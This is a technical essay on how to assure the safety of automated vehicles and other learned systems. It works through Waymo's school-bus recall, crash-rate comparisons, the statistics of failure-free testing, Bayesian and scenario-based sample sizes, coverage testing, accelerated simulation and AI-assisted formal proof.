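Waymo's software had long included a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was impeding a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature itself had not changed and had not caused this behaviour before.

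This reverses the roles in the update problem, because the new part supplied information to an old one. The old safety argument still holds only if the rest of the software acts safely on every prediction the new method makes near a stopped bus. A new method can fail to meet this condition even if it predicts traffic better overall.

Waymo detected the first known event, on 22 September, through its own field monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, completing the fix about eight weeks after the first event. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's estimate of about two million miles a week. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new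 software.

By then the Austin school district had complained, in a letter quoted by GovTech, that the updates were clearly not working as intended. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

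The November correction stopped the software from ranking "don't impede the bus" above "stay stopped", but a mistaken human answer could evidently still have the same effect. A limit tied to the harm would keep the car stationary while its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the reason for moving. This would be less permissive, since a bus with a broken arm could hold up a car for a long time, so somebody would need a safe way to override the limit.

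Five other vehicles passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo car. An envelope learned from the surrounding traffic that morning would have classified passing a stopped school bus as normal.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

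Both statements can be true, and neither gives the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix. If the later incidents span the rest of the school year, about six and a half months, most incidents could have come after the fix even if it cut the monthly number by two thirds. Citations undercount violations because police have to learn of an event and act on it, and the first known event in September led to no citation. A rate such as violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses would settle much of the argument. Still, a complete fix should have left very few later incidents, so the regulator has good reason to ask what caused them.

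Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A cone or a raised hand can make a lane unsafe when it was safe an hour earlier, so the car has to update this part of its envelope while driving rather than wait for the next software release.

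## How much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty

Engineers are uncertain about where the boundary of the envelope lies and about how often harm occurs inside it, and evidence about one may reveal little about the other. Waymo's school-bus fault was a mistake about the boundary, but it added nothing to the company's injury statistics because no car hit anyone. A fleet can also have the correct limits and still crash too often, for instance because its brakes or cameras fail.

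The amount of testing needed also differs. Eight tests were enough to find the car's highest safe speed near the wall, because each test could succeed or fail and either result halved the remaining range. Inside a good envelope, almost every test succeeds, and an expected success provides little information. Rueß and Burton propose that engineers should be as confident as is reasonably possible, by analogy with the principle that risk should be as low as is reasonably possible. How much confidence is reasonable depends partly on the effort needed to gain more.

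### What a record without failures can show

Suppose a machine causes harm with probability p in each hour of operation, independently of other hours. The chance of n hours without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. After n harmless hours, engineers can reject, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives

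n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure. That is 342 years for one machine, or about four months for a thousand machines running day and night. Rueß and Burton mention a target of less than one hazardous event in a billion hours, which would take the thousand machines 342 years. If p is the target rate per hour, the required hours rise from 3/p with no failures to about 4.7/p with one and 6.3/p with two.

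The formula assumes that the machine stays the same and that the recorded hours contain the same mix of situations as future service, a mix Bensalem and colleagues call the operational profile. Engineers would often rather record difficult hours than typical ones. Rueß and Burton observe that five hours on an Alaskan highway add less to a picture of real driving than scenarios from the Gate of India, a crowded landmark in Mumbai. But if a fleet drives only in the hardest places, its hours can be used to estimate the rate of harm only in those places, and the bound doesn't apply to ordinary service without a correction for the difference.

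### Driverless mileage since 2016

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

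Estimating the failure rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. After x failures, the estimate has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

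Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. This still holds for a small test fleet, but it depends on the number of cars they assumed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. However, developers would be collecting this evidence after release, while the public bore the risk.

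Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about 200 times Google's total in 2016. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, weighting the human data towards the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The last column allows for random variation in Waymo's count but treats the human rate as exact.

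| Severity | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |

Kalra and Paddock warned that better cars are harder to assess accurately because they fail so rarely. The count of three serious crashes is an example, since the true average behind it could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 is far below the human figure of 58, so a large improvement makes the comparison with humans easier to settle even though the exact rate is harder to measure.

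Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, because it would have a 5.2 per cent chance of occurring at that rate.

The benchmark is also a modest standard, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The figures cover only surface streets, in cities that don't get much snow, so they provide no evidence about the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes and little about driving in snow. The count of three may be slightly low, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown when it can't obtain a police report in time.

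*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate records and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for other companies, because those companies have to report crashes but not miles.

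Waymo's total combines many software releases, and strictly speaking, the count restarts with each one. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release would need about 3/0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it does better. At two million miles a week, that is a feasible seven weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death, or more than two and a half years with unchanged software. A release could also pass the seven-week test with the school-bus fault still in it, as long as no child was in the way. Waymo therefore uses mileage as a check after deployment and bases the decision to release software on a separate safety case.

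### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they start counting failure-free hours, since they may have analysed its design, tested its components or operated an earlier version. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the failure-free record, but it usually needs a prior, a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. Nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution, and one chosen for convenience can easily make the machine look safer than the evidence warrants.

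Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements about the prior and then assumes the least favourable distribution that agrees with them. Suppose the engineers want to show that the failure rate is at most q, and the earlier evidence makes them confident, with probability θ, that it is at most some smaller value r. In the least favourable case, all of the probability θ sits exactly at r and the rest sits just above q. After n hours without failure, the odds that the rate meets the target are then

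θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(q − r)).

For 95 per cent confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(q − r).

Let q be one failure per million hours and r one per 10 million. If θ is 90 per cent, the engineers need about 830,000 hours instead of the 3 million required by the 3/p rule, or 95 years for one machine instead of 342. If θ is only 50 per cent, they need 3.3 million hours, slightly more than with no prior evidence. In this example the earlier evidence saves time only if θ is above about 56 per cent. The 3/p rule limits how likely the record would be if the machine were bad, whereas the Bayesian result is a probability that the machine is good, which takes more evidence to establish when the prior is weak.

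A single failure can remove the benefit, because the least favourable distribution then places θ on a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure has ruled out that rate, so the confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineers must also justify a lower limit above zero for the failure rate, which means accepting in advance that the machine is not perfect.

Much of the work in this method is therefore justifying θ. For a small monitor or a simple fallback controller, close scrutiny of the code may support a high value, and Rueß and Burton mention estimating a "probability of perfection" this way. A perception network offers no comparable basis, because testers usually find failures in it quickly. Rueß and Burton also warn that several popular methods for quantifying confidence can give implausible results. Waymo's change to its predictions shows that an update can break a feature that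 had worked before, so the record of an earlier release may not justify a high θ for the next one.

### How many normal records a learned envelope needs

An envelope of normal states raises a different question, namely how many records are enough to define what is normal. For some shapes the scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, gives an answer. The engineers fit the smallest envelope of a given form that contains all N recorded samples. If the fitting problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no false optima, and has d adjustable numbers, it is enough to have

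N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With probability at least 1 − β, the envelope then excludes at most a share ε of future normal samples.

A box around the readings of five sensors has a lower and an upper bound for each, so d = 10. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 records after rounding up. (An exact version of the bound needs about a third fewer.)

At most ten records touch the sides of the box and determine its size, so removing any of the others would not change it. A new record falls outside only if it would be one of the ten or fewer that determine the box around all 4,765 records, including the new one. If the records are interchangeable, the chance of this is at most 10 in 4,765, or about 0.2 per cent. That figure is an average over possible recordings. The formula allows a larger share of new records to fall outside, 1 per cent, so that the limit holds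 with near-certainty for the recording the engineers actually have.

Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra records than increasing precision. Reducing β from one in a million to one in a billion takes only 1,381 more records, whereas reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes ten times as many records. More complex envelopes also need much more data. A box around 1,000 neurons has 2,000 bounds and would need about 403,000 images. The formula doesn't apply to an envelope that is itself a neural network, because fitting a neural network is not a convex problem.

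The records must also be independent of each other and representative of future operation. A vehicle that logs ten records per second collects 4,764 in about eight minutes, but they all come from one drive on one road. If the engineers keep one record per trip, they need 4,764 trips.

ε limits how often normal behaviour falls outside the envelope, which is roughly the false-alarm rate, but it does not limit harm. If every trip came from commuters who follow 15 metres behind another car, the guarantee would still hold, because nearly all future trips like these would fall inside the envelope. The engineers still need the failure-free hours to learn how often harm occurs inside the envelope, and a braking formula or a test to learn whether 15 metres is safe.

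### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers often aim for variety rather than volume. They describe the operating context by features such as night or day, wet or dry, and pedestrian present or absent, and try to cover the combinations. Rueß and Burton note that n such features divide the context into 2ⁿ cells, far too many to sample for most interesting systems. They add that researchers have developed less demanding approximations.

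Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that the tests include all four combinations of every pair of features, such as night with rain and night without rain. There are 190 pairs, which gives 760 pair combinations. Each test sets all 20 features and so covers 190 of these, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 760.

The saving comes from ignoring failures that need three or more conditions together. The fatal crash with the white truck involved four conditions. Twenty features have 77,520 four-way cases, and each test covers 4,845 of them, so eight tests cover at most half.

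A passed test also covers only one case within a combination of conditions. "Night, rain, pedestrian" includes pedestrians 50 metres away and 5 metres away, and a car may stop for the first but not the second. Features missing from the list, such as a person lying under the car, stay untested however thoroughly the combinations are covered. Coverage also counts common and very rare pairs equally, so it doesn't estimate how often harm will occur.

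Some developers instead measure coverage inside the network, such as by counting the neurons the tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues find the link between such measures and real defects too weak to guarantee that higher coverage will expose more faults. Pairwise tests are at least defined by road conditions. Eight tests require so little effort that they are worth running, provided nobody treats full pairwise coverage as evidence of a low accident rate.

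### Making rare events common

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as most real ones, so accelerated testing makes dangerous events much more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. The correction, called importance sampling, weights each crash by the probability of its events in real traffic divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that the car under test crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The crash rate is then one per 10 million miles, and observing 100 crashes would take a billion miles. If the simulator produces a dangerous cut-in every two miles, the car has 100 crashes in 20,000 miles, one fifty-thousandth of that distance. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated one, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated crash rate is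 100 × 0.00002/20,000, the same one per 10 million miles.

Real traffic is harder because danger can build up over many small decisions by several drivers. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to safety, so the team removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated drivers otherwise behave as in recorded traffic, and the weights correct for the hostile manoeuvres.

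Researchers tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, adding simulated traffic to what the car perceived. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. If it were 100,000 times faster, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would fall to 88,000.

How well the method works depends on choosing manoeuvres that are dangerous for the car under test, and developers have to choose them using a stand-in model of that car. If the real car has different weaknesses, much of the speed-up can disappear. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues therefore combine several stand-in models and adjust the weight of each to suit the car.

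The weights correct only for changes that the testers made deliberately. If real drivers in the invented example cut in once every 10,000 miles rather than every 100,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs won't reveal the error. Any event that the simulator can't produce gets an estimated rate of zero, and few simulators would have produced the Cruise accident, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

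Once a fleet is in use, its engineers can partly check the simulator by comparing its predictions for frequent events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, with what happens on the road. If these agree, the simulator's prediction for serious crashes becomes more believable, although it still extends beyond what anyone has observed.

### The falling cost of proof

Proofs about an envelope take expert time rather than mileage. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a proved compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Only a few critical programs were worth that much work.

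AI has quickly changed how much work formal proof takes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year project with the same aim in 2024. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length as 180 million lines, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at seL4's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year. This exaggerates the labour saved, because machine-written proofs are probably much longer than necessary, but even a hundredth of it,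 180 person-years, would be large.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when attempting a proof, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to examine the statement that the proof establishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover inputs below 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Proving these properties for a braking program would not show that it brakes when it should.

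For safety envelopes, the most effort is likely to be saved in proving the monitor and fallback software correct. Proving the mathematics of the envelope often takes little effort already, as it did for the adaptive train shield, where software completed most of the proofs. These savings may not extend to large perception networks. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that compute guaranteed bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, while practical networks had millions. The 123 libraries were conventional code, so their proofs are no evidence that this limit has risen.

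Making proofs less work also does not help complete a list of hazards. A company could prove overnight that its train never passes the assigned stopping point and still have no limit that covers a lorry on a level crossing. Finding missing hazards takes separate work, which has diminishing returns. For the forward collision-avoidance system, a second analysis took about as long as the first but added fewer than half as many hazards. If proofs come to take almost no work, a sensible developer will spend more of the budget on second analyses and on measuring whether the assumptions hold.

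| Effort | Uncertainty it reduces | Uncertainty it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A second hazard analysis | Which harms need a limit | Hazards that both analyses missed |
| Proof | Whether the limits follow from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true and the list of hazards is complete |
| Tests aimed at the boundary | Where the boundary lies in the simulator or on the test track | Separate boundaries elsewhere, and how often harm occurs in service |
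| 8 tests covering 760 pairs of conditions | Whether some pair of conditions causes obvious trouble | Failures that need three or more conditions, and their frequency |
| 4,764 independent normal records, for a box with ten bounds | How often normal behaviour will fall outside the learned envelope | Whether states inside it are dangerous |
| 3/p hours without failure | How often harm occurs in the conditions recorded | Where the boundary lies, and the effect of any later change |
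| Justified prior confidence plus fewer hours | The same rate of harm | Whether the prior confidence was deserved |
| Accelerated simulation | How often harm occurs in simulated traffic | Events that the simulator omits or makes too rare |
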